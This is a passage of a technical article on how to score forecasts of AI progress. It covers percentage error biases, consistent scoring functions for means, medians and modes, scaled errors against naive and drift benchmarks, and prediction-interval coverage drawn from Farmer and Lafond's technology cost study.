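The slow forecaster's MAPE is a quarter of the fast forecaster's, although neither understood growth better and their average absolute errors are both 180 minutes. The difference comes entirely from dividing by the actual value, which gives more weight to the period when progress was slow. With a two-year lead time and the same growth rates, the slow forecaster's MAPE would be 47% and the fast forecaster's 750%.

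An analyst who ranks extrapolations of time horizons or training compute by MAPE will therefore tend to pick methods that predict slow progress, and the tendency will be stronger at longer lead times. If the analyst then uses the chosen method to forecast the next few years, those forecasts will probably be too low as well.

For prices, percentage error favours forecasts that overestimate progress, because a lower price means faster progress. Suppose the cost of a fixed capability falls from $1.00 to 25 cents. A forecast of 12.5 cents, which overestimates progress, has an error of 50%, while a forecast of 50 cents, which underestimates it, has an error of 100%. Ranking by MAPE would thus favour forecasters who are pessimistic about AI capabilities but optimistic about prices.

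## Which error measure fits the number a forecaster reports?

A point forecast summarises a distribution in one number, and the summary that minimises expected error depends on the error measure. Percentage error is one example of this. With the same beliefs about AI, Cotra should report her median of 24 hours under some measures and her mean of about 28 under others. Gneiting argues that comparing point forecasts is therefore meaningless unless the measure matches the summary that the forecasters reported. Otherwise, a forecaster may score better in a backtest because of the summary they chose rather than what they knew.

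### Three forecasters and four measures

The simulated asset price that showed the biases of percentage error also shows this wider problem. Each day's price is the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero. That number's variance is 0.05 plus three quarters of the previous day's variance plus a fifth of the previous day's price. The statistician forecasts this variance because it is also the mean of the day's price. It averages 1 in the long run, whereas the optimist always forecasts 5 and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05.

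The table gives average errors over the 100,000 days. The last two columns are fractions, so 1 means 100%.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error / outturn | Error / forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| "Mr. Bayes" | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

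Among the first three, the statistician wins only on squared error. The pessimist narrowly wins on absolute error because the price distribution is so skewed. The statistician forecasts each day's mean, which is too high about 68% of the time. The median is only 0.455 times the mean. The pessimist's forecast is usually far below the median, but its average absolute error is still slightly lower than that of the statistician's forecast, which is far above the median.

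Days when the price is almost zero determine the average percentage error. On such a day, the error is roughly the forecast divided by the price, so the average is nearly proportional to the forecast, and knowing how the prices arise hardly matters. The optimist's forecast and average error are both 100 times the pessimist's.

Mr. Bayes has the same knowledge and beliefs about the price as the statistician, but he learns the error measure before forecasting. He wins or ties in every column by reporting the mean for squared error, the median for absolute error, a number very close to zero for percentage error, and 2.366 times the mean for error relative to the forecast.

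### Consistent scoring functions

A scoring function S(x, y) gives the penalty for forecasting x when the outturn is y. A functional is a rule that turns a distribution into a number, such as its mean, its median or its 80% quantile. A scoring function is consistent for a functional if a forecaster can never expect a better score by reporting something else. Formally, if t is the functional's value for a distribution F, then

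E_F[S(t, Y)] ≤ E_F[S(x, Y)]

for every F under consideration and every alternative report x, where E_F is the average over outcomes Y drawn from F. The function is strictly consistent if only t achieves the minimum. A functional is elicitable if it has at least one strictly consistent scoring function, which means that someone could score forecasters in a way that gives them a reason to report it.

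Many scoring functions can be consistent for the same summary. For example, |g(x) − g(y)| is consistent for the median for any increasing function g. Absolute error uses g(x) = x, and absolute log error uses g(x) = log x, so both reward reporting the median however skewed the distribution is. Squared log error rewards reporting the geometric mean, which equals the median if the distribution is symmetric on the log scale.

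For the mean, the consistent functions have the form

φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where φ is a convex function, one that curves upwards. Setting φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Setting φ(x) = −log x gives a less familiar measure called QLIKE:

y/x − log(y/x) − 1

QLIKE depends only on the ratio of outturn to forecast, so an analyst can average it over series of very different sizes, as with log error. But the best report under QLIKE is the mean. In the running example, the low forecast scores 0.31 and the high one 0.19. This heavier penalty for low forecasts moves the best report up from the median to the mean. QLIKE would suit a forecaster who reports expected spending or expected electricity use.

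Consistency rules out unsuitable measures but doesn't always settle the ranking. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) cites a result by Andrew Patton that the ranking of two imperfect forecasts can reverse when an analyst switches between measures that are consistent for the same summary. The running example comes close to such a reversal, because the low forecast scores better on absolute error in minutes but ties on absolute log error, and both measures are consistent for the median.

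Some summaries, such as the variance, have no strictly consistent error measure, meaning one for which the true value is the only best report. Suppose one forecaster is certain of 60 minutes and another is certain of 960, so both distributions have zero variance. If a measure made zero the best report for both, zero would also be the best report for a fifty-fifty mixture of them, because the expected score for the mixture is the average of the two expected scores. But the mixture has a very large variance. Gneiting notes that the same test rules out other summaries, including, in general, the sum of two different quantiles.

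### The best report for an uncertain time horizon

Suppose a forecaster's distribution for a time horizon is lognormal, with a median of 240 minutes and one standard deviation equal to a factor of 2. The table gives the best report under each measure and compares its expected score with the median's.

| Measure | Best report | Expected score of best report | Expected score of 240 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
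| Squared error (shown as its square root) | 305 minutes | 240 minutes | 248 minutes |
| Absolute error | 240 minutes | 156 minutes | 156 minutes |
| Absolute log error | 240 minutes | 0.80 doublings | 0.80 doublings |
| Percentage error | 148 minutes | 51% | 65% |
| Error relative to the forecast | 388 minutes | 51% | 65% |

For the same beliefs, the best number to report ranges from 148 to 388 minutes, a factor of 2.6, depending on the error measure. Squaring the last two measures before averaging widens the range to 117–493 minutes. The range also widens sharply as the forecaster's uncertainty grows. If one standard deviation were a factor of 3, the best report would be 72 minutes under percentage error, 439 under squared error and 802 under error relative to the forecast.

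The penalty for reporting a number that doesn't fit the error measure also varies. When forecasts are scored by squared error, reporting the median raises the expected root-mean-square error by only 4%, too little for a backtest with few outcomes to detect. When they are scored by percentage error, reporting the median raises the expected percentage error by more than a quarter.

*Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* notes that the same report is best under squared and absolute error only when the distribution is symmetric. A lognormal distribution is symmetric on the log scale, so an analyst can square the log errors or take their absolute values without changing which number a forecaster should report.

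### Trend lines fitted to logarithms

A trend line fitted to logarithms forecasts a median. R-bloggers' *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) notes that this requires the forecast distribution to be symmetric on the log scale. Absolute error and log error therefore fit such a forecast, but squared error in raw units does not.

With the lognormal above, the trend line would forecast 240 minutes when the mean is 305, so its forecasts would be 65 minutes too low on average. A second method that added 27% to each of these forecasts would have a lower expected root-mean-square error, even though it used no more information about AI.

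*Identifying and overcoming transformation bias in forecasting models*, a paper from Amazon, examines models whose forecasts were persistently too low in backtests. The models had been fitted to logarithms, and their errors on that scale averaged close to zero. The bias appeared when the researchers converted the predictions back into the original units.

The usual correction is to multiply the forecast by exp(σ²/2), the ratio of a lognormal's mean to its median. Software defaults differ. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* describes a setting for choosing the median or the mean, while Stat-Ease's *Mean Bias Correction* describes a correction to the mean that users can switch off. Two analysts could fit the same line to the same data and get forecasts that differ by 27%, so a backtest should state whether it used the median or the mean.

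The variance must include uncertainty about the growth rate as well as the scatter around the line, so the correction grows with lead time. For example, the earlier forecaster expected a 60-minute time horizon to quadruple every year, with uncertainty growing as in Farmer and Lafond's model.

| Lead time | Median | Mean | Growth of the mean over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 240 minutes | 305 minutes | 5.1 times |
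| 2 years | 960 minutes | 1,682 minutes | 5.5 times |
| 3 years | 3,840 minutes | 10,038 minutes | 6.0 times |

The forecaster believed in steady growth, but a reader who saw only the means would think they expected progress to accelerate, and a reader who saw only the forecasts that minimise percentage error would think they expected it to slow down.

The correction is also hard to estimate. Suppose a dozen points scatter around a fitted line with an estimated standard deviation of a factor of 2. A 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from a factor of 1.6 to 3.4. Even if the scatter were the only source of uncertainty, the correction could be anywhere from 12% to 110%, which puts the mean between 270 and 503 minutes.

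If a forecaster fully accounts for uncertainty about the variance, the logarithm of the outcome has a t distribution, as in West's argument about percentage error, and the mean of the outcome is infinite. The exp(σ²/2) correction gives a finite mean only because it treats the estimated variance as exact. The median is still 240 minutes. For series as short as those in AI, it is usually better to report the median and score it by log error than to convert it to a mean and score that by squared error.

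### Forecasts of the "most likely" outcome

Forecasters often name the value or year they consider most likely. Taken literally, this is the mode, the peak of the distribution. If a backtest counts a forecast as right when it falls within some distance c of the outcome and wrong otherwise, the best report is the midpoint of the interval of width 2c that contains the most probability, which need not be the mode. Shrinking c brings that midpoint closer to the mode, but almost every forecast then counts as wrong.

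In a 2010 draft, Gneiting wrote that he did not know whether the mode was elicitable. Claudio Heinrich proved in 2014 that it is not elicitable when the distribution can have any density. His proof relied on tall spikes containing hardly any probability, which few real forecasts have. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) proves that the mode is not elicitable even when the distribution must be smooth and have a single peak.

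The proof uses distributions that are almost flat. Suppose two forecasters both think that any outcome between 1 and 10 hours is about equally likely, but one has a slight peak at 3 hours and the other at 8. Under a strictly consistent measure, the first would get the best expected score by reporting 3 and the second by reporting 8. As the peaks shrink, both distributions approach the same flat one, so the two reports must have equal expected scores in the limit. Applying this to every interval shows that the penalty can't depend on the report.

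Another problem with time horizons is that the mode depends on the scale. The lognormal with a median of 240 minutes peaks at 148 minutes on the ordinary scale and at 240 on the log scale. Gneiting describes a measure from survival analysis that avoids this ambiguity by counting a prediction as right if it is within a factor of two of the actual lifetime. Under this measure, a forecast of 240 minutes would be right 68% of the time and a forecast of 148 minutes 58%.

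The result is different for outcomes in separate units, such as calendar years. A score of 0 for the right year and 1 for any other is strictly consistent for the most likely year. This measure is crude, though, because if an event happens in 2029, forecasts of 2028 and 2060 both score 1.

Confusing the mode with the median has already distorted reports about AI forecasts. The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says that the team tried to describe what was most likely, and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode for the timelines. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complains that several newspapers compared its old modal prediction with newer median-based ones, but concedes that it had not reported its old medians prominently.

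Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, had a median forecast of 2028 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence when the scenario appeared, and of December 2030 in January 2026. Measuring the change from 2027 instead of 2028 makes it look about a year larger than it was. Some of the newspapers used another number, the date the group's model gives when every input is set to its median. The AI Futures Project warns that this date can differ considerably from the median of the model's simulated dates.

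### What people report when nobody specifies

Many surveys simply ask for a prediction. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) uses a survey that asks economists for both a single number and a probability distribution for American growth and inflation. Most of the single numbers were close to the middle of the same person's distribution. The rest tended to be more optimistic about the economy than the mean, median or mode of the forecaster's own distribution. An analyst who saw only the single numbers might attribute all of that optimism to the economists' beliefs, when part of it came from how they summarised those beliefs.

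One can sometimes infer from a record of forecasts whether the forecaster was reporting means, medians or modes. Means should have errors that average zero, and medians should be too high as often as too low. Each property should also hold in any subset of the forecasts selected using only what the forecaster knew at the time. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, developed a comparable test for modes and applied all three tests to nearly 4,000 answers to a New York Federal Reserve survey that asked people what they would be earning in four months. The answers were compatible with rational forecasts of the mode, but not of the mean or median. For the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of economic growth, the tests rejected the median and mode but not the mean.

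People asked about their own pay seem to give the most likely figure, while economists working with models seem to give an average. A survey of AI experts that doesn't specify which summary to report could easily collect a mixture. The tests can't identify afterwards which summary each expert gave, because they need far more known outcomes than any AI forecaster has accumulated.

### Gneiting's two remedies

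Gneiting advises organisers to do one of two things before anyone forecasts. They can announce the scoring function, so that forecasters can work out their best report as Mr. Bayes did, or they can ask for a particular elicitable summary, such as the median, and score it with a function that is consistent for it. If a competition uses measures with different best reports, it should let entrants submit a different number for each. As an example of what to avoid, Gneiting cites a US Census Bureau plan to judge one set of population estimates by five measures, including root-mean-square error and MAPE, which no single set can minimise together.

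Whoever chooses an error measure has to decide which errors matter most. Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, describes how Australia's Bureau of Meteorology did this. The Bureau had been asking its staff for temperature forecasts without saying which summary it wanted, such as the mean or the median. A team there judged that the public would prefer five forecasts that were each 1°C off to four perfect ones and a 4°C miss, which ruled out absolute error. The team also thought a 9°C miss was hardly worse than an 8°C one, and squared error exaggerates that difference. They chose Huber loss, which grows with the square of the error up to a threshold, here 3°C, and linearly beyond it. The forecast that minimizes expected Huber loss generally lies between the median and the mean.

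In a backtest of a statistical method, the analyst can apply either remedy, because the method can produce a whole distribution at each past origin, from which the analyst can take the summary that suits the measure. Forecasts published years ago are harder to score. Cotra labelled her central figure as a median, so absolute or log error suits it. If forecasters gave no label, an analyst can score them twice, with a measure consistent for the median and with one consistent for the mean. If the ranking reverses, the forecasters may differ only in which summary they reported. With uncertainty of a factor of 2, the mean is about a third of a doubling above the median, so a gap of that size between two unlabelled forecasts is weak evidence that the forecasters disagree about AI.

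## What should errors be compared with when the series keeps rising?

An average log error of half a doubling is good for a series that grows irregularly but poor for one that doubles at regular intervals. An analyst can judge the forecaster's errors by comparing them with those of a naive forecast, such as "no change". The choice of naive forecast matters more for AI than for most economic data, because some naive forecasts are very easy to beat when a series keeps rising.

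### Mean absolute scaled error

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the best-known measure of this kind, the mean absolute scaled error or MASE, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*:

MASE = average of |forecast − outturn| / q

Here q is the average absolute change between consecutive observations up to the forecast origin. It equals the average absolute error of one-step-ahead no-change forecasts over that period. Because q has the same units as the errors, MASE has no units, and an analyst can average it across series of different scales.

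Hyndman and Koehler wanted a measure that worked on ordinary data. They tried the existing ones on a series from the M3 competition, monthly returns on Disney stock and monthly sales of a lubricant. The returns and the sales both include zeros, which make percentage errors infinite or undefined. The M3 series has repeated values, so the error of a no-change forecast is sometimes zero, and another method's error can't be divided by it. Only MASE worked for all three series, since q is zero only if a series has never changed.

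They then compared four forecasting methods on the M3 data at each lead time. In that comparison, a MASE of 2 means the errors were, on average, about twice as large as the one-step errors of a no-change forecast in the earlier data. The usual dividing line is 1. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) describes a score below 1 as better than the average in-sample naive forecast.

A forecast made twelve steps ahead can easily have a MASE above 1 and still be far better than a no-change forecast made at the same time. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) notes that, for monthly data, the naive method's own MASE need not be 1, because it compares the method's later errors with its historical ones. The blog Modern Forecasting says that a MASE of 1.3 "does not really mean anything".

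In *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, Franses (2015) defends MASE because it suits the standard test of whether two methods are equally accurate. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano's test averages the difference between the two methods' losses and divides that average by its standard error. If the methods are equally accurate, the result should follow a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about ±2 suggests a real difference. But this only works if the losses have a finite mean and variance. Dividing every error by the same q preserves that property, while dividing by something that can come close to zero may destroy it. Franses ran 10,000 simulations in which two equally good models each made 1,000 forecasts. The test behaved properly for squared, absolute and scaled errors, but not for percentage errors, sMAPE or errors divided by the no-change error on the same date.

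The simulated variable had an average of zero and kept crossing it, whereas time horizons and training compute are always positive, so the result is not an argument against log errors for AI series. For a single series with a fixed q, MASE gives the same test result as plain absolute error because q cancels. The test uses a normal approximation meant for large samples, so it is unreliable for a backtest with a handful of overlapping forecasts, whatever the error measure.

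### Exponential growth in raw units

The argument for dividing by q is that a series' average level may shift over time while its step-to-step changes stay much more stable. This is true of a series that grows by a constant amount, but not of one that doubles at every step, because its changes double too.

In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the changes are 1, 2, 4 and 8, so their average, q, is 3.75. A no-change forecast stays at 16. If the next value is 32, the forecast misses by 16 and has a MASE of 4.3. If the value after that is 64, it misses by 48 and has a MASE of 12.8. These scores are high largely because q comes from a time when the values were small.

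The score also depends on how long the history is. When a series never falls, its changes add up to the last value minus the first. After k doublings from a starting value of 1, q is therefore (2^k − 1)/k, and a no-change forecast misses the next value by 2^k, so

MASE = k × 2^k / (2^k − 1) ≈ k

The no-change forecast scores 4.3 after four doublings, 8.0 after eight and 12.0 after twelve. In a rolling-origin test, the method would seem to get steadily worse, even though its forecast is always one doubling too low.

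The distortion is reversed for a falling price. The series 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 also has a q of 3.75, but if the next value is 0.5, a no-change forecast misses by 0.5 and has a MASE of 0.13. Someone who assumed that AI progress would stop would therefore score very badly on capabilities but very well on prices.

Converting the series to logarithms solves this. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, gives the example of the S&P 500 stock index from 1950 to 2009. Its monthly changes in points became much larger as the index rose, but the spread of the changes in its logarithm stayed fairly constant, with a standard deviation of 4.2%. In base 2, the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and q is 1 doubling. A no-change forecast then scores 1 at one step ahead and 2 at two steps, however long the history. The falling price gives the same scores.

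The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't need this repair, because its recent steady rise in points keeps q fairly stable. Its arbitrary zero doesn't affect MASE, which uses only differences.

### Why "no change" is too easy to beat

On a log scale, almost any upward trend line beats a no-change forecast of a rising series. If the series grows by g doublings a year, a no-change forecast underestimates the growth rate by g, so a forecast of ĝ doublings a year beats it whenever ĝ is between zero and 2g. In the running example, where the time horizon rises from 60 to 240 minutes, every forecast between 60 and 960 minutes beats "no change", including some that are nearly four times the actual value.

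For series without a strong trend, a forecast of "no change" is a strong benchmark. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) describes a test that Schnaars published in 1984, using five-year-ahead sales forecasts for 98 consumer products. "No change" was as accurate as any of the five other extrapolation methods. No one would expect it to do as well for training compute, which keeps rising.

Scaling by q also treats fast growth as if it made a series hard to forecast. A series that doubles at regular intervals is easy to predict but has a large q. Farmer and Lafond avoid this problem by dividing errors by the usual size of each technology's shocks.

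A better benchmark assumes that past growth continues. One version, the random walk with drift, starts from the last value and adds the average past change. On a log scale, this multiplies the last value by the average past growth factor. Another version fits a straight line to the logarithms and extends it. Nau points out that the drift is the slope of a line from the first data point to the last, and that the random walk's forecasts always start from the latest value. The fitted line passes through the center of the data and hardly moves when one new point arrives.

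Suppose the time horizon in the running example had been 3.75, 7.5, 15, 15 and 60 minutes at yearly intervals up to the forecast origin. The low and high forecasters both missed the actual value of 240 minutes by one doubling. The last column shows that error divided by the benchmark's error.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Benchmark's log error | Forecasters' relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 minutes | −2 doublings | 0.50 |
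| Straight line in logs | 85 minutes | −1.5 doublings | 0.67 |
| Random walk with drift | 120 minutes | −1 doubling | 1.00 |

The low forecast of 120 minutes is the same as the forecast from a random walk with drift. Compared with "no change", the low forecaster seems to have halved the error, but they only assumed that past growth would continue.

The straight line does worse than the drift forecast here because its value at the origin is only about 45 minutes, while the actual value is 60. That low start is a disadvantage if the latest jump was real. If the 60 was partly a lucky measurement and the next value is 80, the straight line is only 0.08 doublings too high and the drift forecast 0.58 too high. Farmer and Lafond's results for technology costs favour starting from the last value, which makes drift the better default.

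Drift's main weakness is that it depends entirely on two data points, so the choice of starting date matters a great deal. Nau notes that the S&P 500 rose by about 0.56% a month on average from 1950 but stagnated in the 1970s. Using METR's doubling times for AI, continuing the growth rate of the whole series multiplies the time horizon by about 3.6 in a year, while continuing the rate since 2023 multiplies it by about 6.9. An analyst who chooses the period after seeing the outcomes can pick one that makes the benchmark easy to beat, so analysts need to fix the rule for choosing it in advance and apply that rule at every forecast origin.

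### Comparing errors at the same lead time

Even with a better benchmark, dividing errors from two-year forecasts by errors from one-step forecasts is unfair. The relative mean absolute error instead divides the method's average absolute error by that of the benchmark, run from the same origins at the same lead time. Unlike MASE, this ratio is easy to interpret. A value of 0.8 means that the method's errors were on average 20% smaller than the benchmark's over the same period.

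This ratio also avoids problems that electricity forecasters have found with MASE. epftoolbox's *rMAE*, part of the documentation for a set of price-forecasting tools, notes that two methods fitted to different lengths of history have different values of q, so their MASEs are not comparable. A combination of such methods has no obvious q. The MASEs of an AI trend fitted from 2019 and one fitted from 2023 would not be comparable either.

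A relative error means little unless the analyst names the benchmark. In the epftoolbox documentation, one set of neural-network forecasts for a single electricity market has a relative error of 0.40 when the benchmark is the price at the same hour a week earlier, and 0.53 when the benchmark uses the previous day's price from Tuesday to Friday.

Many forecasters report a skill score, which is 1 minus the relative error. A relative error of 0.96 becomes a skill of 4%, and zero means no improvement on the benchmark. Skill scores are easy to explain, but they have a maximum of 100% and no minimum, so a few bad results can dominate an average. A forecast with half the benchmark's error scores 50%, while one with twice the error scores −100%.

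Root-mean-square scaled error is the version of MASE for squared errors. It divides the mean squared error by the mean squared one-step change in the earlier data and takes the square root. It is the better choice for forecasts of a mean, such as expected electricity demand, or when large misses do disproportionate harm. It has the same problem with exponential growth when calculated in raw units. In the doubling series, a no-change forecast of 16 scores 3.5 when the next value is 32.

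### Averaging ratios across series

Suppose a method halves the benchmark's error on one series and doubles it on another. The relative errors are ½ and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which suggests the benchmark is better. If the two methods swap roles, the mean is still 1.25 and now suggests the opposite. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, use this example to argue for the geometric mean, which is 1 in both cases. They show that MASE is an arithmetic mean of such ratios, so it overrates the benchmark. Series with a very small q can also dominate MASE.

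One way to combine errors from different series is to calculate a relative error for each series, average their logarithms, weighting each by the series' number of forecasts, and convert the result back. A study of monthly sales data for 412 products used this method to test whether experts' adjustments had improved a computer's forecasts. The adjustments raised MAPE from 48% to 57% but reduced error by 10% as measured by the geometric mean of relative errors. An analyst of AI trends could combine errors for compute, prices and time horizons in the same way, using log errors within each series.

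The geometric mean works badly for individual forecasts, because a single perfect forecast makes it zero. The slow and fast forecasters described earlier were each exactly right in one year and two doublings off in the other. A benchmark that expected two doublings a year would have missed by one doubling both times. Each forecaster's relative errors are therefore 0 and 2, and their geometric mean is 0, a perfect score. If the analyst averages the errors within the series before dividing by the benchmark's average error, both forecasters get 1, no better than the benchmark. Davydenko and Fildes think that more than five forecasts per series are usually enough to avoid a related bias. Few AI series have a long enough history to supply that many one-year-ahead forecasts without overlap.

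### Uneven release dates

MASE assumes that observations come at regular intervals, such as months or years. AI developers release models at irregular intervals, so "one step" might be three weeks or nine months.

A forecast's MASE depends on how many releases the progress is spread over. Suppose the longest time horizon of any model rises by four doublings in two years. The average absolute change between successive values, q, is one doubling if the rise takes four releases and half a doubling if it takes eight. A forecast that is wrong by one doubling has a MASE of 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, although progress was identical. Adding models that set no record also changes q, because the series then falls as well as rises. If successive log values are 0, 1, 0 and 2, q is 1.33 doublings, but it is 1 if the analyst keeps only the records.

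Measuring steps in calendar time fixes this. The analyst can take the best result from any model released so far at the end of each quarter, or interpolate daily between releases, as Epoch AI does. Sampling more often adds no evidence, because a daily series built from twelve record results still contains only twelve measurements.

Another choice is whether to count the benchmark's growth from the forecast origin or from the release date of the model that holds the record. Suppose the record is 60 minutes, the model was released six months before the origin, and past growth was two doublings a year. The one-year forecast is 240 minutes if growth is counted from the origin and 480 if it is counted from the release date. If the outturn is the standing record on a fixed date, counting from the origin is reasonable, because that record will usually be some months old too. If the outturn is a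 new model's result on its release date, the count should start from the previous record's release date.

For records read off at fixed dates, a usable benchmark is

b = y₀ × 2^(ḡτ)

where y₀ is the record at the origin, τ is the lead time in years, and ḡ is the average number of doublings a year over a fixed period before the origin, such as three years. The relative error at each lead time is then

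average of |log(forecast / outturn)| / average of |log(b / outturn)|

with both averages taken over the same origins. A value below 1 means that the method did better than assuming past growth would continue.

This ratio becomes unstable when growth is very steady, because the benchmark's error is then close to zero. If the benchmark misses by 0.05 doublings and a forecaster by 0.1, the forecaster's relative error is 2, even though the forecast was within about 7% of the actual value. Reporting the benchmark's average error in doublings next to the ratio makes such cases easy to spot.

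## How often does the truth fall inside a fitted trend's prediction interval?

A forecaster can beat the drift benchmark and still be badly wrong about how uncertain the forecast is. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a given probability. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. If a forecaster issues a hundred 90% intervals, about 90 should contain the outcome. Coverage well below 90% means the forecaster was overconfident, and coverage well above 90% means the intervals were too wide.

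Suppose the low forecaster in the running example has a lognormal predictive distribution with a median of 120 minutes and a standard deviation of a factor of 2. The 90% interval runs from 38 to 375 minutes and contains the actual value of 240. If the standard deviation is a factor of 1.5 instead, the interval runs from 62 to 234 minutes and just misses it. The high forecaster, with a median of 480 minutes, also captures the actual value with a factor of 2 and just misses it with a factor of 1.5. Coverage is the same in minutes and in logarithms, because taking logs preserves the order of the actual value and the ends of the interval.

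A count of hits and misses ignores where in the distribution each outturn fell. The probability integral transform, or PIT, records this. It is the probability that the forecaster gave to values at or below the outturn:

PIT = F(y)

Here F is the cumulative predictive distribution and y is the observed value. The PIT is 0.84 for the low forecaster and 0.16 for the high one with the wider distributions, and 0.96 and 0.04 with the narrower ones.

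An outcome's PIT (probability integral transform) value is the probability that the forecast gave to a result at or below that outcome. If the predictive distributions are right, the PIT values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The central 90% interval contains the outcome exactly when the PIT value is between 0.05 and 0.95, so a histogram of PIT values shows the coverage of every central interval at once. Values piled up at both ends mean the intervals were too narrow, and a pile in the middle means they were too wide. A pile near 1 means the forecasts were too low.

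### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

Charts of fitted trends often have a shaded band around the line. The band may be a confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the position of the line is. A future value will also scatter around the line, so a prediction interval has to be wider. For a straight line fitted to n logarithms, the two variances are

line: σ² × (1/n + d²/S)

new value: σ² × (1 + 1/n + d²/S)

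Here σ is the standard deviation of the scatter around the line, d is the time between the center of the data and the forecast date, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the past dates from that center. The extra 1 in the second formula accounts for the scatter of the new value itself.

If twelve quarterly values scatter around a fitted line by half a doubling, and the line reaches 240 minutes in the next quarter, the 90% confidence interval runs from 163 to 353 minutes and the 90% prediction interval from 115 to 502. An analyst who mistakes the confidence interval for the prediction interval will have a range that contains the next value only 64% of the time.

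More data makes this mistake worse. With 100 past values, the line's position is estimated so precisely that its 90% confidence interval would contain the next value only about 26% of the time.

Even a correctly calculated prediction interval for a line can be far too narrow, because the formula treats each year's deviation from the line as temporary. Nagy and colleagues made this assumption when they fitted regression lines to technology costs. If shocks accumulate instead, uncertainty grows much faster with lead time. In the twelve-quarter example, moving from one quarter ahead to four widens the line's prediction interval by only 12%, but more than doubles the interval for a random walk with drift.

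### Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond ran the most thorough test of such intervals, using data on technology costs. They started with 66 technologies, including transistors, beer, solar modules and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They modeled each technology's cost as a geometric random walk with drift, where μ is the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost and K, the technology's volatility, is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks.

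At each forecast origin, they estimated μ and K from only the five most recent yearly changes, which takes six years of data. They then forecast every later year in the record. This gave 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for lead times of up to 20 years.

With K included, the earlier formula for how errors grow with the lead time τ is

expected squared log error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The variances of τ independent shocks add up to τK². The average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster adds that average τ times, which multiplies its variance by τ².

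When m is 5, the two parts are equal at a lead time of five years. At twenty years, the error in the growth rate accounts for four fifths of the total. A longer record reduces only that part. When Farmer and Lafond increased m from 4 to 16, the errors fell about as much as the model predicted.

Dividing each log error by the square root of this quantity puts very different technologies on one scale. For American milk, whose yearly volatility is about 2%, a one-year forecast that misses by 10% is off by more than four times the usual amount. For DNA sequencing, whose yearly volatility is about 0.83 in natural logs, the same miss is about a tenth of the usual size.

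Because the forecaster estimates K from only m = 5 changes, the scaled errors follow a Student t distribution with m − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom instead of a normal distribution. A 95% interval must therefore extend 2.78 estimated standard deviations each way instead of 1.96. The same t distribution applies to every technology and lead time, so thousands of errors from 53 short records can be pooled to test one prediction.

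### Shocks that carry over

The basic model failed this test. Its predicted squared errors were too small by about a factor of two, well outside the range that chance could explain. Farmer and Lafond then allowed part of each shock to carry over into the next year:

change in log cost = μ + v(this year) + θ × v(last year)

Here v is a new random shock each year and θ is the autocorrelation parameter. Setting θ to 0.63 made the predicted errors agree with the actual ones.

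This value of θ makes long-run errors larger than a forecaster would expect from year-to-year changes. A shock of size v moves the log cost by v in the first year and by another 0.63v in the second, for a total of 1.63v. Each year's shock therefore adds 1.63², or 2.66, times the variance of v to the variance of the long-run error. But the yearly changes from which the forecaster measures volatility have a variance of only 1 + 0.63², or 1.40, times that of v. The first variance is 1.9 times the second, which accounts for the missing factor of two.

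Using data up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Setting θ to zero and leaving everything else unchanged lowers that estimate to 1.3%.

They chose 0.63 to match the size of the errors, so a match in average size is no evidence for the model. The stronger evidence is that one number worked across twenty lead times and that the scaled errors roughly followed the predicted t distribution. The forecasts overlap heavily, and milk alone, with 79 years of data, supplies about a fifth of the 6,391. They therefore checked the fit by simulating thousands of data sets with the same structure as the real one. Depending on how they measured the gap, 16% to 21% of the simulated data sets differed more from the t distribution than the real errors did, so they could not reject the model.

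When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ directly from the cost records, the average was only about 0.25, which the test rejected. The gap suggests that 0.63 also compensates for other factors, such as changing trends or differences in autocorrelation between technologies. Using 0.63 corrects the width of the intervals, but that value may not describe how shocks spread.

The choice of technologies also favours the method. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster early in the record could not have done. One of the 13 technologies they dropped was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. If someone picks a trend today because it has looked steady so far, its intervals may contain the true value less often than the backtest suggests.

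### The effect of too little variance

If a forecaster's normal distribution has half the true variance, its standard deviation is too small by a factor of √2. Its 95% interval then extends only 1.39 true standard deviations each way instead of 1.96, and covers about 83% of outcomes. About one outcome in six falls outside the interval, when the forecaster expected one in twenty. Similarly, the 90% interval covers about 76% of outcomes and the 50% interval about 37%.

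This calculation assumes that the forecaster's only mistake is to ignore carry-over, but with short records there are usually others. The table shows roughly what happens to a 95% interval with a five-year lead time and five past changes as the forecaster leaves out one source of uncertainty after another.

| Sources of uncertainty in the interval | Actual coverage |
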